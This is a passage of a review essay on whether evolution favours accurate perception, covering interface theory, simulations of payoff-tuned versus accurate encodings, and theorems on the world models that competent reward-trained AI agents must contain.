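That count is doubtful. The number n(n − 1)/2 covers only pairs of different territories, so it leaves out the cases in question, where both strategies choose the same territory. If the two choices were unrelated and every territory equally likely, they would coincide with probability 1/n, and the bound would hold easily. But the choices are related, because both depend on the same probabilities and payoffs. When each percept leaves no doubt about the state, the two strategies always agree. They should also agree often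 when the states consistent with a percept have similar payoffs. The stated probability thus depends heavily on allowing payoffs to vary arbitrarily from state to state.

### Which distinctions an encoding keeps

A proper comparison of encodings has to separate how much information they carry from whether it is the right information for the task. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) does this for a world with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the task is to name the left-hand digit.

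One encoding puts 00 and 01 in one category and 10 and 11 in another. It always leaves two possibilities open, so it carries one bit of information, and an animal that uses it to name the left-hand digit is always right. Another encoding merges 00 with 10 but keeps 01 and 11 separate. Half the time it identifies the state exactly, which gives two bits, and half the time it leaves two possibilities, which gives one. It therefore carries 1.5 bits on average, but an animal that uses it is right only 75% of the time. The animal must give the same answer for 00 and 10, which have different left-hand digits. If the task were to name the right-hand digit, the animal with 1.5 bits would always be right and the other would have to guess.

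A result that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953 explains why an animal cannot gain by seeing less if the information is free. When some categories of an encoding are split and none are merged, an animal with the finer encoding can ignore the new distinctions and respond to both halves of a split category as it did before. It then does the same thing in every state and earns the same payoff. If treating the halves differently would earn more, it can do that instead, so its best payoff cannot fall.

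Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues checked every case in their small world. Its four states can be grouped in 15 ways, and across three tasks there are 135 comparisons in which one grouping refines another. The finer grouping allowed a higher payoff in 90 of them and an equal payoff in 45. A grouping with less information can do better only if it keeps a distinction that the other lacks. When they compared all the groupings with one another, on single tasks and combinations of tasks, the less informative one did better in only 60 cases and the more informative one in 296.

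A two-bit encoding that separates all four states and the one-bit encoding both give a perfect score on the left-hand digit. If each bit used reduces the payoff by any amount, the one-bit encoding does better. If that reduction is more than half the value of a right answer, seeing nothing and guessing is better still.

This explains the results of the 2010 games. Exact perception splits every category of a three-percept encoding, and it won until Mark and colleagues deducted a penalty for using it. Neither of the three-percept encodings refines the other, so the payoff-tuned one could win by keeping more useful distinctions. The games are good evidence that an animal with few percepts should use them to track what affects its payoff, but they give no reason to think that accuracy is harmful in itself.

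### Seeing and doing

In the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, John Hummel objected that the simulations equate perception with behaviour. Most animals can change how they respond to a thing without changing how they see it. Hummel also thought that Hoffman and colleagues had given the accurate animal a useless set of percepts. In their illustration, it sees four colours that each cover a quarter of the range of quantities. The payoff peaks where yellow meets green, so the two colours are worth the same on average and the animal cannot pick out the best quantities. Hummel suggested shifting the colours so that yellow covers the peak, and letting the animal learn to prefer yellow.

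Hoffman, Singh and Prakash replied in *Exploring the interface theory of perception* that equal ranges give the best estimate of the true quantity, so shifting them sacrifices accuracy for payoff. That is a fair point, although the shifted colours would still preserve order. The 2010 games had already allowed both of Hummel's changes. Their order-preserving animals had well-placed boundaries and could prefer yellow to green, but they still lost to the payoff-tuned ones. Payoff tuning can let an animal do equally well with fewer percepts. In the soda-can example, a forager that tells apart "0 to 2", "3 to 7" and "8 to 10", and prefers the middle group, averages 6.0 with three percepts, while the payoff-tuned forager averages the same with two.

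Hummel's other point, about changing environments, is harder to answer. Suppose the best quantity is 50 today and 75 tomorrow. An animal that sees quantities in order can learn to prefer a higher range, but a payoff-tuned animal sees 75 and 25 as the same, so it cannot learn to prefer one to the other. Singh and Prakash reply that nothing prevents payoff-tuned animals from adapting just as quickly. But these animals would have to change their percepts, which is a larger change than learning a new preference and may take generations. Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, also argue that a changing environment favours partly accurate perception, even when both kinds of organism use the same number of bits.

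The reply also cites the can-collecting robots, whose perception and behaviour evolved together over hundreds of generations. Only payoff-tuned encodings appeared in the last generation, which shows that the result does not depend on holding behaviour fixed. However, the best number of cans was always five, so the experiment does not test Hummel's case.

The philosopher Manolo Martínez modelled the objection in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019). Martínez first rebuilt Hoffman's game with four percepts and a single peak in the payoff. The best order-preserving encoding scored 0.48 and the best payoff-tuned one 0.67, on a scale where the best possible resource is worth 1. The gap is much larger than in 2010, probably in large part because the order-preserving animal now had to choose whatever it ranked highest, even when that meant getting too much of the resource.

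Martínez then considered beetles that choose trees by smell and bark colour, as some bark beetles do. In the model, payoff peaks at a smell strength of 0.2 on dark trees and 0.8 on light ones, and the two colours are equally common. The beetle perceives colour separately from smell. A smell encoding tuned to only one kind of tree scored about 0.40, and one tuned to both peaks scored 0.44. An encoding that preserved the order of smells scored 0.66, because the beetle could choose the weakest smell on dark trees and the strongest on light ones. Order-preserving encodings scored highest whenever the two peaks were more than about one standard deviation apart.

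The sense of smell in this model cannot be tuned to payoff because the payoff depends on something that the nose doesn't detect. It does better to report the smell and leave the rest of the beetle to combine it with the colour. The comparison is a little unfair, though, since the beetles with payoff-tuned encodings followed the same preferences on both kinds of tree. An encoding could give up some of the order and still work well, as long as it kept weak smells apart from strong ones and the beetle took account of the bark. The example shows that an animal may need distinctions that have no fixed value to it, which is a weaker conclusion than that it needs to see things in their true order. (The same pressure arises when one encoding has to serve many tasks.)

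### Perception as a desktop

Hoffman draws a much larger conclusion, the interface theory of perception, which compares what we perceive to a computer desktop. The icon for a text file may be blue and rectangular, although the file is neither. The icon is useful because it lets people edit the file without dealing with the circuits behind it. In a later handbook chapter, *The Interface Theory of Perception*, Hoffman argues that space and time are our desktop and physical objects are the icons on it. On this view, they are the wrong terms for describing reality, rather than slightly inaccurate pictures of it. Hoffman accepts that DNA does not exist when nobody perceives it, and that neurons cause none of our behaviour. In his view, it is still wise to avoid snakes, just as it is wise not to drag an icon to the trash and lose months of work.

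The games do not support such a sweeping claim, because their payoffs depend on real quantities and even a payoff-tuned percept carries some accurate information about those quantities. The forager that recognises "3 to 7" cans is right that the number falls in that range. Hoffman often cites male jewel beetles, which tried to mate with beer bottles that were glossy, dimpled and brown like the females. Martínez reports the philosopher Jonathan Cohen's reply that the beetles may have correctly perceived a shiny brown surface. In a rejoinder to Cohen, published in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), Hoffman says that percepts do not accurately represent payoffs either, and only need to be good enough to beat the competition. But such percepts could still be accurate in some respects, so this gives no reason to expect them to be wrong about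 everything.

One objection is that the argument undermines its own evidence. The theory of evolution is about organisms, food and DNA, so if these are only icons, the theory that led to this conclusion seems to be false. Hoffman answers that the argument needs only the abstract core of Darwinism (variation, selection and retention), which could operate on things of any kind. Once we have used that core to show that objects are icons, he says, we can discard the rest of the theory.

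Hoffman is right that one can assume something in order to refute it without contradiction. But the abstract core does not show that selection shaped human perception, or what the payoffs were. The evidence for this comes from fossils, breeding and molecular biology, all of which people know about through perception. If we cannot learn through perception what such things are really like, it is hard to see why anyone should trust the premise. Plantinga's argument against naturalism relies on a similar difficulty.

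Hummel objected that if the theory were true, nobody could ever know it. Singh and Prakash replied that the theory is not solipsism, since it assumes a world outside the mind, and that it makes predictions that experiments could refute. One prediction is that no physical object has a definite position, momentum or spin when it is not observed. They said that many experiments in quantum physics have tested this without contradicting it. But standard quantum mechanics predicts the same results, and in some interpretations of it particles always have definite positions. The experiments therefore offer no particular support for a theory about how perception evolved.

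## One way of perceiving, many tasks: how variety pushes selection towards accuracy, 2015 to 2026

The animals in Hoffman's games made only one kind of decision, but real animals use the same senses for many purposes. From 2015, several authors argued that this variety of uses makes selection favour more accurate senses.

The vision researcher Barton Anderson made an early version of the argument, as Dalla Riva recounts in *Between Interface and Truth* (March 2026). Animals correct shortages and excesses within their own lifetimes. If a body works best with a moderate amount of salt, a sense tuned to payoff would give the same signal for too little salt as for too much, because both are equally bad. The animal would know that something was wrong, but not whether to eat salt or drink water. Anderson concluded that the signal should rise steadily with the amount of salt even though the payoff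 does not.

The argument depends on the animal having more than one thing to do. In Hoffman's games a quantity had a single payoff, whereas here each remedy has its own, and eating salt helps in one state and harms in the other. Three percepts, for "too little", "about right" and "too much", would be enough, so the argument doesn't quite show that the animal needs a graded scale. An animal that sensed only that something was wrong could also try one remedy and switch if it felt worse, although this would be slow and sometimes dangerous.

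In 2012, Hoffman and Singh had raised the more general question of whether an encoding that has to serve many fitness functions becomes more accurate as their number grows. They saw no principled reason why it should, but thought the question would stay open until someone built detailed mathematical models.

### Evolving one encoding for many payoffs

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, used simulations to test whether having many tasks favours accurate perception. In their example, a frog needs moderately salty pools for its eggs but finds the best food in fresh water. A sense tuned only to the eggs' needs would not distinguish fresh pools from very salty ones, so the frog could not use it to find food.

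In each simulation, 1,000 agents choose among 11 quantities of a resource. Each agent sees every quantity as either red or green, with the colours initially assigned at random. In every round, the agents are offered between 2 and 11 of the quantities, and a payoff function determines what each quantity is worth. Agents know which function applies but cannot change their colouring to suit it. They work out which colour is worth more on average and take a quantity of that colour. After 100 rounds, agents leave offspring in proportion to their total payoff. Offspring inherit their parent's colouring, except that each quantity's colour has a one in 1,000 chance of switching.

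Berke and colleagues ran this for 1,500 generations. They tested nine numbers of payoff functions, from 1 to 2,000, with 1,000 simulations for each. Every function had a single peak, with its position and sharpness chosen at random. They excluded functions that only rose or only fell, because payoff-tuned colourings would then have been accurate automatically.

They counted a colouring as accurate if it preserved order, meaning the red quantities were either all smaller or all larger than every green one. Only about 1% of random colourings meet this condition.

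| Payoff functions | Runs in which the most common colouring was accurate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

The 8% with a single function arose largely by chance. If the best quantities happen to lie near one end of the scale, a colouring that separates them from the rest also preserves order. With 2,000 functions, 82% of all agents in the final generation split the scale into five quantities of one colour and six of the other. Another 11% had nearly the same split but gave one quantity at the end of the scale the wrong colour.

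This accuracy is modest, since an agent with an even split can tell low quantities from high ones but not 1 from 5. Berke and colleagues conclude that people "perceive the world as it is, after all", which is a much stronger claim than a result from two colours can support. Their result does count against Hoffman's claim that selection drives order-preserving perception to extinction whenever payoffs rise and fall.

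Accuracy needed hundreds of randomly chosen payoff functions, but such functions often resemble each other. Berke and colleagues therefore ran further simulations with only two functions and varied how much they overlapped. When the two were almost identical, about 10% of runs produced an accurate colouring. This rose to 91% when they overlapped by about half, and to 100% when they overlapped by about a tenth. Two very different tasks can therefore be enough, but such pairs make order easy to preserve. If two single-peaked functions barely overlap, one peak lies well below the other, and a single boundary between them serves both tasks.

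### When two states can share a percept

Dalla Riva's theory explains these results and gives a more general definition of accuracy. Each task assigns a value to every state of the world and is weighted by how often it comes up and how much it matters. The animal gets a percept, knows which task it faces, and estimates the value as well as it can. Its loss is the square of its error, averaged over states and tasks.

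The theory is built on the task distance between two states, a and b:

σ²(a, b) = weighted average over tasks of (f(a) − f(b))²,

where f(a) is the value of state a on a given task. The distance is zero only if the two states have the same value on every task with positive weight.

Now suppose that an encoding merges a and b, so that they produce the same percept. Let π(a) and π(b) be the frequencies of the two states, and let π(C) be the combined frequency of all the states that produce this percept. The merger adds

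π(a)·π(b)·σ²(a, b) / π(C)

to the animal's average loss. With just two states, this is the spread of their values around their average, which is the animal's best estimate. With more, the losses from all the merged pairs add up to the total.

Merging two states is therefore free if no task with positive weight distinguishes them, and otherwise it always costs something. If every pair of states differs on some task, Dalla Riva also gives a minimum loss for any encoding that merges anything:

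loss ≥ (frequency of the rarest state)² × (smallest task distance).

If some pair does not differ on any task, the smallest distance is zero and this bound is not useful, but the formula for each merged pair still applies.

An encoding has task-relative accuracy if it keeps every distinction that some task requires, even if it ignores all the others. Unlike the definition that Berke and colleagues use, this one does not depend on order. An animal that gave each of the 11 quantities its own percept would count as fully accurate even if the percepts were in a scrambled order, as long as it knew what each one was worth.

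The number of distinctions an animal needs never falls as it takes on more tasks. Suppose two states have an average squared difference of σ² over T equally weighted tasks, and differ by d on a new one. The average becomes (Tσ² + d²)/(T + 1), so if σ² was positive, the new task can lower this average but cannot bring it to zero. But if a lineage stops facing a task, merging the states that only this task distinguished no longer reduces fitness, and mutations can then erase the distinction.

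Perception does not become accurate at a particular number of tasks. Even a single task requires every distinction if it gives each state a different value. The soda-can robots could treat three cans and seven cans alike without losing any payoff only because both were worth exactly 6. If seven had been worth 6.01, treating them alike would have lowered the robots' payoff, but by so little that selection would have had hardly any effect. The size of the differences in value is therefore more informative than the number of distinctions.

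### Four states and two tasks

The world with four equally common states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, illustrates the formula. If the animal only has to estimate the left-hand digit, two percepts are enough to avoid all error, one for 00 and 01 and the other for 10 and 11.

Now add an equally weighted task, which is to estimate the right-hand digit. States that differ in one digit are at a distance of 0.5, because they differ by 1 on one task and by 0 on the other. States that differ in both digits are at a distance of 1. The encoding that worked perfectly before now merges two pairs at a distance of 0.5, and its average squared error is

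2 × (1/4 × 1/4 × 0.5) / (1/2) = 0.125.

A direct check gives the same answer. The animal still makes no error on the left-hand digit. It knows nothing about the right-hand digit, so its best estimate is 0.5 and its squared error is 0.25. The average of 0 and 0.25 is 0.125.

| States that share a percept | Percepts | Error, left digit only | Error, both digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
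| 00 with 01, and 10 with 11 | 2 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 00 with 11, and 01 with 10 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 00 with 01 | 3 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 00 with 11 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| None | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With both tasks, every pair of states is some distance apart, so only four percepts remove all error. An animal with three percepts can have half the error of the best two-percept encoding, but only if the two states it merges differ in only one digit. If it merges 00 with 11, it does no better than an animal with two well-chosen percepts.

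Dalla Riva also calculated where selection and mutation would take a population in a four-state world. With enough percepts for the tasks, at least 93% of the population ended up with task-relative accuracy. With two percepts and two kinds of task, the population settled on encodings that lost as little as possible.

### Too few percepts, or too little difference between tasks

The agents in the simulations by Berke and colleagues had two percepts for 11 quantities, so they could not tell every quantity apart. Dalla Riva's theory suggests why they evolved an even split. Suppose there are four equally common quantities, 1 to 4, and four equally weighted tasks. Each task has a different best quantity, and the value of any quantity is 3 minus its distance from the best one. The task distance is then 1 between quantities one step apart, 3 between those two steps apart, and 5 between those three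 steps apart.

An animal with two percepts does best by merging quantities 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, which gives a loss of 0.25. If it merges 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, as an animal tuned to middling quantities would, the loss is 0.75. Although no task rewards the animal for preserving order, the order-preserving encoding has the lower loss because neighbouring quantities have the most similar values over the whole range of tasks.

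The tendency towards order depends on payoffs changing smoothly along the scale. Berke and colleagues would expect no such tendency if neighbouring quantities had unrelated payoffs, but they argue that perceiving the quantity would then be useless. That seems too strong, because an animal with enough percepts could still learn what each quantity was worth.

Dalla Riva's larger simulations suggest that how tasks differ matters more than how many there are. These simulations had 11 states, 11 available percepts, populations of 500 and six families of tasks. In one family, every pair of states differed substantially, and about 63% of the population evolved a separate percept for every state. The figure was about 17% in the next most favourable family and close to zero in the others. An encoding chosen at random would have a separate percept for every state about once in 7,000 tries. Within each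 family, the number of tasks the animals faced per generation hardly affected the result.

This result appears to conflict with those of Berke and colleagues because the two studies vary different things. In Berke and colleagues' study, the number of payoff functions determines which tasks exist for the whole run. Dalla Riva draws new tasks from the same family every generation, so a larger number mainly makes selection across the same mixture of tasks less noisy.

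In these simulations, a population's low error was also poor evidence that its members distinguished all the states that mattered to them. The average error was similar across the six families, and if anything it was highest in the one where accurate encodings were most common. Most animals in that family were accurate, but the mutants that weren't made serious mistakes. In the other families, animals could merge nearly equivalent states with almost no loss, and selection was too weak to remove these mergers as fast as mutation produced them.

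### Must one encoding serve every goal?

The argument assumes that an animal can't change its encoding to suit its current goal. If the animal in the four-state world could switch between a left-digit encoding and a right-digit one, two percepts would be enough to make perfect estimates on both tasks. But its sense organs would still have to register both digits, so accuracy would still be needed at an earlier stage.

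Berke and colleagues defend the assumption with visual illusions such as the Müller-Lyer, in which two equal lines seem to differ in length even to someone who has just measured them. They also discuss a report that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. In later work the effect vanished when experimenters gave participants another explanation for the backpack, which suggests that participants had been guessing what the experimenters wanted. But Berke and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is controversial and that their conclusion depends on it. Partial flexibility is probably common, for example through attention. Dalla Riva treats this flexibility as reducing the variety of tasks that each encoding has to serve, which would leave perception accurate but coarser.

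An animal can also have several senses, each with its own task. Berke and colleagues concede that if an animal perceives along more dimensions than it has tasks, each dimension could become tuned to the payoff of one task. Suppose one of the frog's senses signals whether a pool suits its eggs and another signals whether it contains food. Fresh pools contain food but are bad for eggs, moderately salty pools suit eggs but contain no food, and very salty pools are bad for eggs and contain no food. Although each sense is tuned to a payoff, together they distinguish all three kinds of pool. The egg sense fails Berke and colleagues' test because it does not preserve the order of saltiness, but the frog has full task-relative accuracy.

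The animal must also know which task it faces. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues score animals on mixtures of tasks but make them use one response rule throughout, much as an animal would have to if it did not know its current goal. Suppose such an animal must name the left-hand digit half the time and the right-hand digit the other half. If it distinguishes all four states, it can answer correctly at most 75% of the time, because 01 and 10 call for different answers on the two tasks. An animal that sees only the left-hand digit also gets 75%. If both animals know the task, the one with four percepts gets every answer right, while the other stays at 75%.

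Extra perceptual distinctions therefore help an animal only if it can use them differently for different goals. If it can't, its many tasks amount to a single task with an averaged payoff, and the argument for payoff-tuned perception applies again. The dung beetle could be an example, since Berke and colleagues suggest it may have only one use for its ball of dung.

### What information costs

Suppose now that each bit of information the animal in the four-state world keeps carries a fixed penalty, measured in the same units as its error. With two equally weighted tasks, keeping either digit reduces the average error by 0.125, so the animal should keep both digits if the penalty per bit is smaller than that and neither if it is larger. If the right-hand digit matters only a tenth of the time, keeping it reduces the average error by 0.025, while keeping the left-hand digit reduces it by 0.225.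 At any penalty between these figures, the animal should keep only the left-hand digit and guess when a task depends on the right-hand one. A distinction that helps only with a rare task can therefore reduce error by less than the penalty for keeping it.

The result also depends on which aspects of perception carry a penalty. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues compare penalties for sensory distinctions, total capacity (whether or not the animal uses it), categories in use and bits retained. The size of penalty at which a different encoding becomes better depends on which of these is penalised. None of the penalties is based on measurements of real organisms. Berke and colleagues assumed that all colourings carry the same penalty, but they note that a colouring with one boundary may be easier to build than one with several. Penalties would then favour order-preserving encodings, whereas the deductions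 in Hoffman's early games favoured payoff-tuned encodings over exact perception.

Marzen and DeDeo (2015), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, asked how much an organism has to remember as its environment becomes more complex. In their model, an organism tries to minimise

D + R/β,

where D is the average harm from confusing one state with another, R is the number of bits it keeps, and β is larger for organisms that process information more cheaply. The answer depends on the harm done by the least harmful confusion, which they call d_min.

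An organism that tolerates more harm than d_min can stop adding bits even if the number of states keeps growing. New states bring new near-equivalents, which it can group with states it already recognises. In one version of the model, an organism that accepts 1% of the harm from random guessing never needs more than 6.6 bits, or roughly a hundred percepts. An organism that wants D to be below d_min has to keep at least

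(1 − D/d_min) · log₂ N

bits, where N is the number of states. To get down to half of d_min, it needs about 5 bits for a thousand states and 10 for a million.

Marzen and DeDeo infer that organisms in increasingly complex environments should end up close to d_min, where they are just able to make the subtlest distinctions that matter. As processing takes fewer resources, organisms can make finer distinctions until they reach that point, after which every increase in complexity pushes them back. The prediction comes from a model in which the harm from each confusion is largely random, and Marzen and DeDeo did not test it on real animals.

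The model qualifies Dalla Riva's result. Adding tasks never reduces the number of distinctions needed for zero error and may make it very large, but an animal that can tolerate small errors may need only a small fraction of those distinctions.

### When one mistake does more harm

In Marzen and DeDeo's model, some perceptual mistakes can do more harm than others. Mistaking a tiger for a bush is much worse than mistaking a bush for a tiger, while mistaking a tiger for a lion may hardly matter. An organism with limited perceptual capacity should therefore distinguish tigers from bushes, but could use one percept for tigers and lions.

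Dalla Riva's main results use squared error, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Dalla Riva also suggests that catastrophic penalties for certain errors can only increase the loss from merging the states involved, and so strengthen the pressure to tell them apart. A larger penalty does increase this loss, but only up to a point. Suppose that 1% of the shapes an animal sees are tigers and the rest are bushes, that it cannot tell them apart, and that the penalty for a false alarm is one unit. If the penalty for a miss is 10 units, the animal should ignore every shape, and it loses 0.1 units per shape on average. If the penalty is 100 units, it should flee from every shape, and it loses 0.99. Raising the penalty to 1,000 units leaves that loss unchanged, because the animal already flees every time.

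Selection for accurate perception can also weaken when one kind of error does much more harm than the other. If false alarms are nearly harmless, an animal that flees from everything loses almost nothing, so there is little selection for eyes that can tell a tiger from a bush. Whether the smoke-detector principle favours better perception therefore depends on how much harm false alarms do.

The example of the two big cats also points to a limit of Dalla Riva's measure. If an encounter with a tiger is worth −100 and one with a lion −90, an animal that perceives them as the same can no longer estimate the value exactly, so its error grows. But it should flee in both cases, so its behaviour does not change. Other scoring methods that reward exact estimates also require such distinctions, but selection that acts only on behaviour does not, and so may need fewer of them than the theory implies.

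### When the environment changes

A changing environment can create variety even for an animal with a single goal. In *Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception*, Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2021) imagine sparrows that eat worms. The sparrows catch the larger worms, so the worms evolve to be smaller and the same number is worth less. A sparrow whose perception is tuned to the old payoff will keep looking for that number, while one that perceives both number and size can look for a place with more or bigger worms.

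Their first model gives two animals the same amount of information. Two features of the environment rise and fall in cycles, x = a·cos t and y = b·cos εt, and the true payoff is

x + y − xy/I,

where I is a constant. The accurate animal perceives x and y and estimates the payoff as x + y, ignoring the interaction between them. The payoff-tuned animal always expects the payoff that was correct at the start.

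With a = b = 1, I = 4 and ε = 1/2, the payoff-tuned animal is exactly right at the start and the accurate one is off by 0.25. A quarter of the way through the first feature's cycle, the accurate animal is exactly right and the payoff-tuned one is off by about 1.04. The payoff-tuned animal stays ahead for a short while after the start, and it is exactly right again whenever both cycles return to their starting points. Angelucci and colleagues are therefore wrong to claim that the accurate animal does better at all times after the start.

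The comparison is also rather one-sided, because the payoff-tuned animal has a fixed expectation and does not respond to its surroundings, whereas the payoff-tuned animals in Hoffman's games could tell a good territory from a bad one. The model shows that an outdated expectation can be worse than an incomplete but current picture, which few people would dispute.

Their second model asks how much an animal should know. There are N features that could matter, and the animal keeps track of K of them. In each generation f harmful changes occur, and each change that the animal misses costs it w. Its expected loss is

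f·w·(1 − K/N) + K·c/(N − K),

where c sets the cost of information. The second term grows without limit as K approaches N, so knowing everything is never worthwhile. The loss is smallest when

K = N·(1 − √(c/(f·w))).

If c equals w, an animal that faces one harmful change per generation should track nothing. With four changes it should track half the features, and with 100 changes, 90% of them. In later work, Angelucci et al. describe such information as only apparently useless, because gathering it lowers fitness at once but raises it in the long run. They say their model is only a sketch. It leaves out beneficial changes and assumes that every feature is equally likely to matter. Mattes returned to changing environments in 2026, using the code and data that Berke and colleagues had published, according to Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues.

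Dalla Riva's theory can cover some of these cases if each payoff that a lineage repeatedly faces counts as a separate task and the animal can learn which payoff currently applies. The theory does not cover a payoff that the lineage has never met. Berke and colleagues point out that people constantly take up new goals, such as using a tree branch to replace the leg of a desk. Selection cannot have preserved any distinction for that task, so a person can manage it only if older tasks, such as choosing a branch for a weapon or a walking stick, already required people to see how long, straight and strong a branch is.

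## What success under reward requires an AI system to know: theorems from 2020 to 2026

An animal needs to make only the distinctions that matter for its tasks, and researchers have proved similar results about AI systems. In reward training, the tasks are whatever the developer scores. A system with one narrow task can succeed with a poor model of its surroundings, but one that succeeds at enough different goals must contain considerable information about how the world responds to its actions. The theorems define "enough" precisely, but they assume success and do not explain how training would produce it.

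### Models that only have to get values right

Some AI systems plan with an explicit model, which predicts the results of actions before the system takes them. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked how accurate such a model has to be. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. To judge a policy, a planner starts with a rough estimate v of what each state is worth and repeatedly improves it:

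new estimate for state s = average of [r + γ·v(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of estimates, if they produce the same update for every policy and every estimate in those sets.

Suppose a robot pulls a lever and lands in room A, B or C, which are worth 0, 5 and 10. In one building it always lands in B. In another it lands in A half the time and in C half the time. Pulling the lever is worth 5 on average in both buildings, so the robot can plan equally well in either with a model in which the lever always leads to B. In the second building, that model is always wrong about where the robot lands. If the robot is then given a second task there in which only room B has value, the model will lead it to expect a reward it can't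 get by pulling the lever.

Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and estimates never enlarges the set of equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 transition probabilities that can vary freely. Suppose the policies together try every action in every state, and the planner uses k estimates, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. Then at most 2,000 − 100k of the probabilities remain free, which is up to 1,000 with ten estimates and none with twenty.

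Grimm and colleagues argued that this principle explains the success of several systems, including MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and Atari games without being given the rules. Its designers trained its internal model to predict rewards, values and good moves, without requiring it to reproduce the board. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) contrasts this approach with classical methods, which are designed without regard to how the model will be used and may use capacity on irrelevant details. Later theorems addressed the reverse question of what an agent must know if it succeeds.

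### Decisions that survive a change in the environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. The paper describes the environment as variables linked by cause and effect. The changes are local interventions, which alter one variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing a thermometer at 20 degrees or adding 5 degrees to every reading. The agent must also cope with mixtures, in which each of several interventions happens with some probability. The agent is in effect told which change or mixture applies, and it chooses a policy to suit.

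If the agent chooses optimally under all these mixtures, its policies reveal which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, for everything that affects its payoff. The proof uses the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp is on. An experimenter switches the lamp on with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. If the agent changes its bet from "off" to "on" when q reaches 0.2, the two outcomes must be equally likely there. The lamp must therefore be on 37.5% of the time when nobody interferes, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5.

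Interventions also reveal the direction of causation. An agent can normally guess whether it has rained from whether the grass is wet. But if someone has soaked the lawn with a hose, the agent should ignore the grass. An agent that had learned only that rain and wet grass go together could not know this.

Richens and Everitt also showed that when an agent is slightly less than optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may miss weak causal links. They showed the converse too: an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose nearly optimal policies after such changes. The theorem has rare exceptions, such as a variable that affects only another's spread and not its average.

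Its other conditions are more restrictive. The agent's decision must not affect the environment, so the theorem covers classifying a photograph but not walking across a room. The agent must also handle every mixture of local interventions, including those on variables it cannot observe. Few real systems are likely to come close to this level of robustness, so the theorem describes an ideal more than any existing system.

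### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions do change the world. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees the current state. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

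The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next time step or eventually. A more complex goal can be an ordered sequence of these, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

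The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to some depth n,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(the best possible agent succeeds).

The number δ is the agent's largest shortfall, so an agent with δ = 0.2 always succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent never acts at random, so the same goal and history always lead to the same action.

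Suppose someone wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. They give the agent a choice of two tasks, both of which involve pressing the button ten times:

- pull the left lever first, and then have the door open at most k times;
- pull the right lever first, and then have the door open more than k times.

The agent cannot do both, so its first move shows which task it is pursuing. If the door opens 30% of the time, the chance that it opens at most twice in ten presses is 38%, and the chance of at most three times is 65%. An optimal agent therefore pulls the right lever when k is 0, 1 or 2, and the left lever when k is 3 or more. An observer who sees only this switch can conclude that the door opens between about 26% and 35% of the time. If δ is 0.2, the range widens to about 24% to 38%. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the environment.

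More presses narrow the range. In N presses, the number of times the door opens has mean Np and standard deviation √(Np(1 − p)), where p is the true probability. Far from the mean, one task is much easier than the other, so a competent agent has to choose it. Richens and colleagues show that the switch must come within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean. N presses make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1, so dividing by N gives

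error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The table shows this limit for p = 0.3.

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best agent, at goals ten times as long, therefore has the same limit on its error as an optimal agent at the shorter goals. The actual error can be much smaller, and it shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n when δ is small and the goals are long.

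The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the door opens once in a thousand presses, the limit on an optimal agent's error at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the true probability. The agent could therefore succeed at all its goals while treating the event as impossible. The theorem does not guarantee that a capable agent knows about a rare event, even if the event matters a great deal, as meeting a lion does to an impala.

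### Agents that look only one step ahead

The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals all concern the next step. To choose between two buttons, such an agent needs to know only which is more likely to work. It would choose the same button whether the two worked 2% and 1% of the time or 99% and 98%. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal one-step agent's choices cannot be used to bound any single transition probability. In their proof, all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

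This does not mean that the choices contain no information. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, studied agents that maximise a single reward, with a policy that depends only on the current state. They assume that an observer initially considers all possible environments equally likely. Learning which policy is optimal then gives the observer exactly

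(number of states) × log₂(number of actions)

bits of information. The reason is that swapping the effects of different actions can make any policy as good as any other was before, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. This holds even if only the next step is rewarded, provided the agent might start in any state.

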